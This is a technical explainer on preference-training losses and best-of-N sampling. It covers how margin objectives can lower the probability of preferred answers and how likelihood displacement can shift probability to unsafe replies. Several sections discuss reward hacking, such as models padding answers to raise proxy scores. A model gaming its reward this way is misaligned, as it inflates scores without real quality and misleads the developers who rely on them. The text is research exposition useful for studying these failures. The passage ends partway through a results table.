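# Margin objectives, close preference pairs and best-of-N sampling: how they relate to reward hacking

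## Preference pairs, margin objectives and best-of-N sampling

A language model that has only learned to predict text gives both good and bad answers to the same question. Developers have two broad ways of getting more good ones. They can train the model on comparisons between answers, or they can leave it unchanged, have it write several answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, which is called best-of-N sampling. Most training on comparisons uses a *margin objective*, a loss that depends on the two answers only, or mainly, through the difference between the scores the model gives them. Both approaches are open to reward hacking, where the score rises but the answers do not improve. Margin objectives also have trouble with pairs of very similar answers. Whether this trouble is a cause of reward hacking depends on the details of the losses and the sampling.

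### From a labelled pair to a reward model

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled better (the preferred answer) and the other worse (the dispreferred answer). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

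That label records only which answer won, not why or by how much. GPT-4's answer named the right man, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and a single comparison cannot show how much each of these differences contributed to its win. We will use "quality gap" to mean how much better one answer really is than the other.

The usual way to turn such labels into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one,

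$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so we can only learn differences in reward from comparisons.

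To estimate the rewards, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then train this *reward model* to make the observed labels likely, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin, the preferred answer's score minus the dispreferred answer's. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, and at a margin of 3 it is 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers it, even if only slightly.

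The next stage trains the language model itself to produce answers with high reward. Doing only that is risky, because the reward model is an estimate, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses. The standard objective therefore has a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

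In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the same model before preference training began. KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by taking the log of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over answers that $\pi$ produces. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on this objective is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

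### How DPO does without the reward model

The two-stage procedure is cumbersome because it involves several models and constant sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reduces it to one ordinary training loss. Its method, DPO, is the best known of the direct alignment methods, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

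The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can run backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

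$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of the label that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities. Making the labels as likely as possible then gives the DPO loss for a pair:

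$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward-model loss with each reward replaced by an *implicit reward* computed from the language model itself. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model.

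If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the dispreferred answer's, the margin is about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53%. For the formula to predict 95%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about six trillion. Such a large factor is more plausible than it sounds, because answers hundreds of words long have tiny probabilities to begin with, but a small $\beta$ does allow very large changes.

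The gradient of this loss pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the dispreferred answer's down, with equal weight. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so a training step can raise both log-probabilities or lower both. The weight on the two pushes is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

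### Four losses of one form

Several other methods turn out to be close relatives. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO and two rivals, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), all minimise $f(m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards,

$$m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

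and that they differ only in the curve $f$. SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. It keeps DPO's curve, shifts it by a constant $\gamma$, and changes the score inside the margin to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word):

$$m' = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

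| Method | Loss for one pair | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | Starting point: a wider margin always lowers the loss |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-m)$ | The push stops once the margin reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The margin has a fixed target, and overshooting it costs as much as falling short |
| SimPO | $\log(1+e^{-(m'-\gamma)})$ | No reference model, scores averaged over length, and an extra margin $\gamma$ |

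When a pair's margin reaches 3, DPO still widens it, but with a gradient about a tenth as large as at a margin of zero. SLiC stops changing the margin, and IPO reduces it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed IPO to prevent a form of overfitting in DPO. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, they consider a pair where the preferred answer would win with 80% of raters. If only three people rate it, all three will agree about half the time, and the preference will then look certain. With one label per pair, it always looks certain. The Bradley–Terry model can match certainty only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best DPO solution gives the dispreferred answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. They argue that a separately trained reward model is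 less exposed to this problem because in practice it underfits the labels, which acts as regularization. IPO builds regularization into the loss itself.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presented SLiC as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. That version used plain log-probabilities and added a term for ordinary supervised training. The form in the table, which includes the reference model, is a later refinement. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a hinge-loss variation of DPO. The difference between the two versions matters because a supervised term acts directly on one answer's probability and the margin does not.

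SimPO addresses a different problem. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely *than it was*, while a model generating text favours whatever is likely now. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, which is no better than chance. SimPO separately adds a constant $\gamma$, called the "target reward margin". Raising it improved quality at first, but quality fell when it became too large. The loss keeps falling beyond this margin, as DPO's does, so $\gamma$ is not a ceiling despite its name.

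Researchers have not settled how much the choice among these losses matters. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. SimPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO, 11.8% for IPO, 10.9% for the original SLiC-HF and 8.4% before preference training. Tang and colleagues, however, found similar performance across curves once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. SimPO's lead is compatible with that finding because SimPO changes the score as well as the curve. The gap between DPO and IPO is harder to reconcile with it, and may reflect the models, the data or the tuning.

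Because the reference model is fixed during training, the losses for DPO, IPO and the later SLiC all vary only with the ratio between the two answers' current probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes them explicitly as functions of that ratio. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) extends this form to about ten methods and notes that the reward-model loss fits it too. It concludes that the margin specifies the difference between the answers but not each answer's own probability, so even the preferred answer may become less likely.

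The four losses also leave out the size of the quality gap between the two answers. A pair with one correct answer and one nonsensical answer gets the same label and the same loss curve as a pair of nearly equal answers. Some variants try to account for the gap. *AMaPO* (2025) compares methods by how they set the margin, including one that uses an outside reward model to set a different offset for each pair.

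### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This needs no loss function. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it and reinforcement learning as the two usual ways to optimise against a reward model.

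Best-of-N sampling selects among a model's answers without changing its weights, so every answer it returns is one the unchanged model generated. Training, by contrast, can make answers common that the original model would almost never have generated. Training requires a lot of compute once, whereas best-of-N requires generating and scoring N answers for every question.

Best-of-N sampling also makes different demands on the scorer. A margin objective uses the size of the score difference in each pair, while best-of-N uses only which candidate scores highest, so doubling every score or shuffling the bottom half of the candidates changes nothing. When N is large, the winner comes from the upper tail, the small share of answers with the highest scores, so scoring errors there matter most. A reward model can be right about most pairs and still be wrong in the upper tail.

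The reward model used in best-of-N sampling has usually been trained on preference pairs with a margin objective. Problems with the pairs could therefore affect which responses best-of-N selects, even if nobody changes the language model.

Margin objectives and best-of-N sampling are both still used in current work. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues call a reward model followed by reinforcement learning the standard two-stage framework, whose first stage uses a margin objective, and they name DPO as the most notable one-stage alternative. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still measures best-of-N, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as scorers. For mathematics and code, developers can also train directly against a program that checks the answer, without preference pairs.

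### Proxy reward, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Developers want answers that are true, useful and safe. This quality is the *true reward*, which is too expensive to measure for every answer. Training or selection instead raises a score called the *proxy reward*. To study the gap between the two, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimise against a small model and measure the gold score at each point. Other experiments use a correctness check as the true reward.

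*Over-optimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. It is a milder problem if the proxy only overstates the gain in quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so a gain of two points on the proxy brings an average gain of only one point in quality, but quality keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. Noise of this simple kind therefore cannot be the whole explanation when quality falls, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

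*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through outputs whose true reward is no higher, and may be lower. Length is the simplest example. Suppose a scorer measures quality correctly but adds half a point for every hundred words. A good 100-word answer worth 2 points scores 2.5, while a padded 400-word answer worth 1.5 scores 3.5. Best-of-N returns the padded answer, and training against this scorer would teach the model to pad. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place verbosity in the most common class of reward hacking, where models amplify surface features that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

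Reward hacking does not require a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models wrote longer and longer answers during DPO training, while their win rate eventually stopped improving.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some two ways of behaving in opposite orders. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would rank them the other way round. Over all probabilistic ways of behaving, which include those of a language model, every pair of rewards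 is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two agree on every ranking. The definition is therefore of little use for distinguishing a training run that is going well from one that is going badly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a much stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only when a model optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base model. Suppose the proxy climbs throughout a run, while true quality starts at 0, peaks at 5 and ends at 3. The strict test finds no hacking, because 3 is still above 0. Under the plain definition, the decline from 5 to 3 is hacking if the proxy rose during it because the answers got worse. The run is over-optimised under either definition.

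## How a wider margin can lower the probability of the preferred answer

A margin objective can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, with DPO on human comparisons of chatbot replies. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the dispreferred answers by 26.35, so the margin widened by 14.45. A fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely, which for a hundred-token answer is an average drop of about 11% per token. Such a fall can be harmless if the probability moves to other good answers, but the loss does not ensure that it does.

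### One training step on one pair

Yuan and colleagues explain these falls by working out what a single DPO step does to each answer. Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the preferred and the dispreferred answer. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_w$, a list with one number per model parameter that gives how fast $\log \pi_w$ rises when that parameter increases. Let $g_l$ be the same for $\log \pi_l$. A DPO step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

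$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ is DPO's margin. $C$ is always positive, so it sets the size of the step but not its direction.

For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This gives

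$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right).$$

The squared norm $\|g_w\|^2$ is the inner product of $g_w$ with itself, and it is large when small parameter changes strongly affect the preferred answer's probability. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive when parameter changes that raise one answer's probability also tend to raise the other's. This product appears in both formulas, so the change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this *gradient entanglement*.

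Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative. A small enough step on a pair therefore never narrows that pair's margin, but there are three ways for it to widen:

| Size of $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\|g_w\|^2$, below $\|g_l\|^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
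| Above $\|g_l\|^2$, below $\|g_w\|^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product cannot exceed both squared norms, because the margin would then shrink.

Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.5$. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by $C(1 - 1.5) = -0.5C$ and the dispreferred answer's by $C(1.5 - 4) = -2.5C$. The margin grows by $2C$ even though both answers become less likely. If the inner product is $-0.5$ and the norms stay the same, the preferred answer's log-probability rises by $1.5C$ and the dispreferred answer's falls by $4.5C$, as the developer wanted, and the margin grows by $6C$.

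Swapping the norms in the first example makes both answers rise, by $2.5C$ and $0.5C$. That can be the worse outcome in safety training, where the dispreferred answer may be harmful.

### Why both answers usually fall under DPO

The formulas treat the two answers symmetrically, yet reports of DPO training mostly describe the probabilities of both answers falling. One condition that favours this is a positive inner product, which *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical in practice. This is unsurprising, because two answers to the same prompt are usually in the same language, on the same topic and in a similar style.

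The dispreferred answer also tends to acquire the larger gradient. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then turns the logits into probabilities. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues note in *GAW-PO* (2026) that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. That is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 95% and 1.6 for one with 20%. Training makes the dispreferred answer's tokens less likely, which increases the answer's gradient and makes the case in the second row of the table more likely.

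*Rethinking DPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the logarithm. Raising a probability from 10% to 15% adds 0.41 to its log, while lowering it from 10% to 5% subtracts 0.69. From the same starting point, lowering the dispreferred answer's probability therefore widens the margin more than raising the preferred answer's probability by the same amount.

Once a preferred answer's probability starts to fall, it usually keeps falling. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, without label noise, DPO widens the log-probability margin without limit, roughly as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$, where $t$ is training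 time. At $\beta = 0.1$, every tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 23 to the margin.

### Losses that weight the two answers differently

DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the dispreferred answer down with equal weight. For a general loss, let $d_w$ be the weight on the upward push and $d_l$ the weight on the downward one, both positive. The changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\, g_w\cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta\left(d_w\, g_w\cdot g_l - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right).$$

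When the inner product is positive, the preferred answer rises and the dispreferred answer falls only if

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}.$$

In the first example above, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ would have to lie between 1.5 and 2.67 for the preferred answer to rise and the dispreferred answer to fall. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both answers fall. At a ratio of 2, the changes are proportional to $+0.5$ for the preferred answer and $-1$ for the dispreferred one. At a ratio of 3, both answers rise. Above 5, both still rise, but the dispreferred answer rises faster, so the margin shrinks.

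Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Its width depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, that cosine is 0.75. As the cosine approaches 1, the band narrows until almost no weighting works.

This condition lets us compare the common losses by their ratios. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds a term rewarding a high probability for the preferred answer. The supervised term in SLiC-HF does the same. In the table, $\lambda$ is the weight on that term.

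| Loss | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Ratio stays at 1 and the steps shrink |
| IPO | 1 | Ratio stays at 1 and the steps stop at the target margin |
| SimPO | Length of the dispreferred answer divided by length of the preferred answer | Ratio stays the same and the steps shrink |
| CPO | Above 1 | Ratio rises without limit |
| SLiC-HF | $1+\lambda$ | Past the target margin, only the upward push remains |

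SimPO's ratio comes from averaging log-probabilities over length. If the preferred answer is half as long as the rejected one, it gets twice the weight per token. This can help because a longer answer has more tokens contributing to its gradient. If the norm of the gradient grew in exact proportion to length, SimPO's weights would offset the difference. In practice, the norm also depends on how likely the tokens are and how closely their gradients align, so the correction is approximate.

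*ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO when the preferred answer was the shorter of two chains of reasoning. In one of its pairs, both chains solve an exponential equation by rewriting both sides in the same base, setting the exponents equal and solving the resulting quadratic. *ChainPrune* explains the decline with the analysis of Yuan and colleagues, in which the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rise or fall together.

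The likelihood term in CPO and SLiC-HF adds an upward push on the preferred answer that stays constant as the margin grows. In CPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the ratio of the upward push on the preferred answer to the downward push on the dispreferred one is 2 at a margin of zero, which is inside the range of the example. At a margin of 3, when the pair is nearly learned, the ratio is about 11.5 and the likelihood term dominates. The preferred answer no longer falls, but the dispreferred answer now rises with it.

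Yuan and colleagues compared margin-based losses by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of their summaries. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred summaries mostly rose or fell together. Both fell under DPO, while losses with a likelihood term raised the log-probability of the preferred summary and tended to raise that of the dispreferred one too. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on Pythia-2.8B, where DPO and IPO often lowered the probabilities of both answers and CPO could raise both.

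That comparison also included losses that score each answer separately instead of through a margin. With one of them, DIL-BCE, the ratio stayed near the middle of the band, and the preferred answer kept its probability while the dispreferred answer's probability fell. With another, DDRO, the ratio sometimes left the band on Pythia-2.8B, and this pattern disappeared. Dropping the margin therefore allows a loss to weight the answers well but does not guarantee it.

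Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO changes the ratio during training. It multiplies the dispreferred answer's term by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks as that answer's tokens become improbable. This makes the ratio $1/g$, so the preferred answer gets relatively more weight when the dispreferred answer's gradient is likely to be large. On Pythia-410M, the two versions of the gate produced rises of 1.17 and 1.30 instead of the fall of 11.90, and the margin grew by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.45.

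In the same experiments, IPO cut the fall in the preferred answer's probability to 0.95 without changing the ratio, because it stops widening the margin at a target value. DPO-Shift, which weakens the dispreferred term on a global schedule rather than pair by pair, still left a fall of 10.60. The size of the fall therefore depends on where the loss stops widening the margin as well as on the ratio.

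Other recent losses combine several of these techniques. *SLIME* (2026), for example, adds a likelihood term for the preferred answer and a penalty that grows when tokens of the dispreferred answer become extremely unlikely.

### Answers that share most of their words

The inner product can be large because the two answers share wording. Yuan and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the answers differ in one token in the middle. They prove that, in a simplified model, a DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer's differing token, lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it, and leaves the probabilities of the tokens before it unchanged.

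Suppose each word is a token in the answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies inland". Before the name of the city, the model predicts the same words from the same context in both answers, so the two gradients are identical there and cancel in $g_w - g_l$.

At the name of the city, the context is still the same but the words compete. If the model gives "Canberra" probability $p_w$ and "Sydney" probability $p_l$, a step on the logits changes their log-probabilities by

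$$C(1 - p_w + p_l) \quad\text{and}\quad -C(1 + p_w - p_l).$$

The first change is always positive and the second always negative. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, they are $+0.8C$ and $-1.2C$. In this model, widening the margin between two one-word answers would therefore not lower the probability of the preferred one.

After the city name, the two answers use the same words again, but in different contexts. Suppose the model gives "inland" a 90% chance after "Canberra" and a 70% chance after "Sydney", and gives the rest to a single alternative word. The gradient of the log-probability of "inland" with respect to the two words' logits is $(0.1, -0.1)$ in the preferred answer and $(0.3, -0.3)$ in the dispreferred one. DPO moves the logits by $C$ times the difference, $(-0.2, 0.2)$. If the model treats the two contexts as alike, so that one update shifts the logits in both, "inland" becomes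 less likely after either city. Its log-probability falls by $0.04C$ in the preferred answer and by $0.12C$ in the dispreferred one.

This is a small example of the case in the second row of the earlier table. The gradient is larger in the dispreferred context because the model gives the word a lower probability there. The fall of $0.04C$ for "inland" is much smaller than the rise of $0.8C$ for "Canberra", but twenty later words with the same fall would cancel the rise, and a longer shared ending would make the preferred answer less likely overall.

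To test the effect of a shared ending, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of sentences. They used three kinds of answer: a single-token label, the label with a short suffix, and the label with a long suffix. The preferred and dispreferred answers had the same suffix, so it carried no information about which was right. With single tokens, training made the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred answer less likely. With suffixes, the preferred answer became less likely, which is consistent with the theorem.

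The experiment supports the shared-endings explanation better than it supports using the gradient condition to predict the outcome of training. In the suffix runs, the measured gradients did not violate the condition for the preferred answer's probability to rise, but it fell anyway. The condition describes one very small step on one pair, whereas training takes larger steps and updates the same parameters for many pairs. Chen and colleagues likewise use their version to derive the signs of the changes, not to predict exact trajectories.

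Larger models also show the cancellation of shared tokens. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the entries in the DPO gradient, $g_w - g_l$, were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for the gradient of the preferred answer alone. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out a drawback of this cancellation, which is that DPO gives the model no direct signal to become more confident about a correct token before the first difference, even if its confidence is still low. The probabilities of these early tokens can still drift, though, because all positions in a real network share parameters and changes elsewhere affect them.

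Two answers with different wording can also have similar internal representations in the model. *Unintentional Unalignment* measures this similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). It reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests could make it refuse less often.

### Normalising the two gradients

Yuan and colleagues proposed two remedies but gave no results for either. The first is to divide each gradient by its own norm, so the step follows $g_w/\|g_w\| - g_l/\|g_l\|$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1-\rho)$ and that of the dispreferred answer in proportion to $-\|g_l\|(1-\rho)$. The first therefore rises and the second falls unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. In the running example, the changes are proportional to $+0.25$ and $-0.5$.

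Normalising is equivalent to setting the ratio $d_w/d_l$ to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. Chen and colleagues derived the same value by looking for the safest ratio when training is noisy. It is the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale, as far as possible from both edges. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients of an existing loss to move $d_w/d_l$ towards this value, so their experiments largely test the first remedy. To save computation, the method estimates the norms from the output layer alone and averages the ratios over successive steps, so individual pairs can still fall outside their own band. On Pythia-410M, it increased training time from about 50 minutes to 59.

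Across several losses and model sizes, calibration made it more likely that the dispreferred answer's probability would fall without the preferred answer's falling too. Its effect on benchmark scores was less consistent. DPO's average rose from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0 on Pythia-2.8B, depending on the averaging, and from 44.80 to 45.28 on Qwen2.5-7B. The other losses on Qwen2.5-7B changed by between $-0.05$ and $+1.33$ points.

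The most striking gain is for Mistral-7B, where calibration raised DPO's average from 24.26 to 36.44. But the uncalibrated model scored about what guessing would give: 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and 22.70% on ARC, which mostly has four. The uncalibrated DDRO model had the same two scores, which suggests that both runs had failed. SimPO averaged 36.36 without calibration and 36.37 with it. On this evidence, balancing the gradients can fix a failing run but adds little to one that already works.

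### Masking the shared tokens

The second remedy is to leave uninformative tokens out of the margin. Yuan and colleagues suggested learning which tokens to keep, with a penalty that favours keeping few. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, tried a simpler rule. They gave zero weight to about fifty of the most frequent tokens in the training answers, such as "the", "and", commas and formatting marks. The model still reads these tokens as context, but their probabilities no longer count towards the margin.

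The mask lowered the average cosine between the two answers' gradients at every checkpoint measured. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.43% to 53.06% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 49.72% to 52.78% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SparsePO, an earlier method that learns its mask, reached 51.40% and 51.10%, respectively. Masking fifty random tokens instead gave 50.18% on the Llama model, so the choice of tokens mattered.

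The number of masked tokens mattered even more. Masking about 25 gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than DPO with no mask. If the benefit came only from removing shared material, we would expect the results to change more gradually with the number of masked tokens. Saini and colleagues do not present the mask as a general solution to gradient entanglement.

*TD-DPO* (2026) studied sycophancy in dialogues about autism intervention. Giving zero weight to all tokens shared by the two answers, rather than keeping some weight on them, lowered the study's main score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. Shared tokens may carry little information about which answer is better, but they still seem to help keep the model's text coherent.

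In GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the mask with graded weights. For each token of the dispreferred answer, the method computes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer and with the average gradient of all preferred answers. A high value means that lowering the token's probability would also lower the probability of preferred answers, so the token gets a smaller penalty. Every weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so no token is ignored.

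Because the preferred answer keeps its full weight, GAW-PO raises the ratio of upward to downward pushes for the pair as a whole, much as Gate-DPO does. It also leaves a net upward push on the shared opening of the two answers, where DPO's pushes cancel. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from the weaker penalty alone.

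At $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO improved modestly on DPO. OLMo 3 7B averaged 41.99 over eleven benchmarks with GAW-PO and 41.02 with DPO, but GAW-PO did worse on three, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The difference was much larger at small $\beta$, where the loss lets the model move further from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached 47.82, its best result. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse the weights for every run on the same data.

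## Similar answers and where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so when a preferred answer loses probability, other answers must gain it. Under DPO the dispreferred answer usually loses probability too, and the gain then goes to answers that no rater compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, ICLR 2025) calls this problem *likelihood displacement* and defines it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss.

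Displacement is *benign* if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "I can't help with that" to "I won't help with that". Users will hardly notice if the lost probability goes to "Sorry, I can't assist", but if it goes to "Sure, here is how", the training has made the model less safe.

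### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to long answers, interactions between many training pairs, models too small to fit the data, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary. They took statements from Persona, a dataset for probing models' attitudes, and asked three open models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) whether they would say them. Each answer was a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After a short round of supervised training on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. They repeated this for ten prompts per pair and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

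| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
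| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

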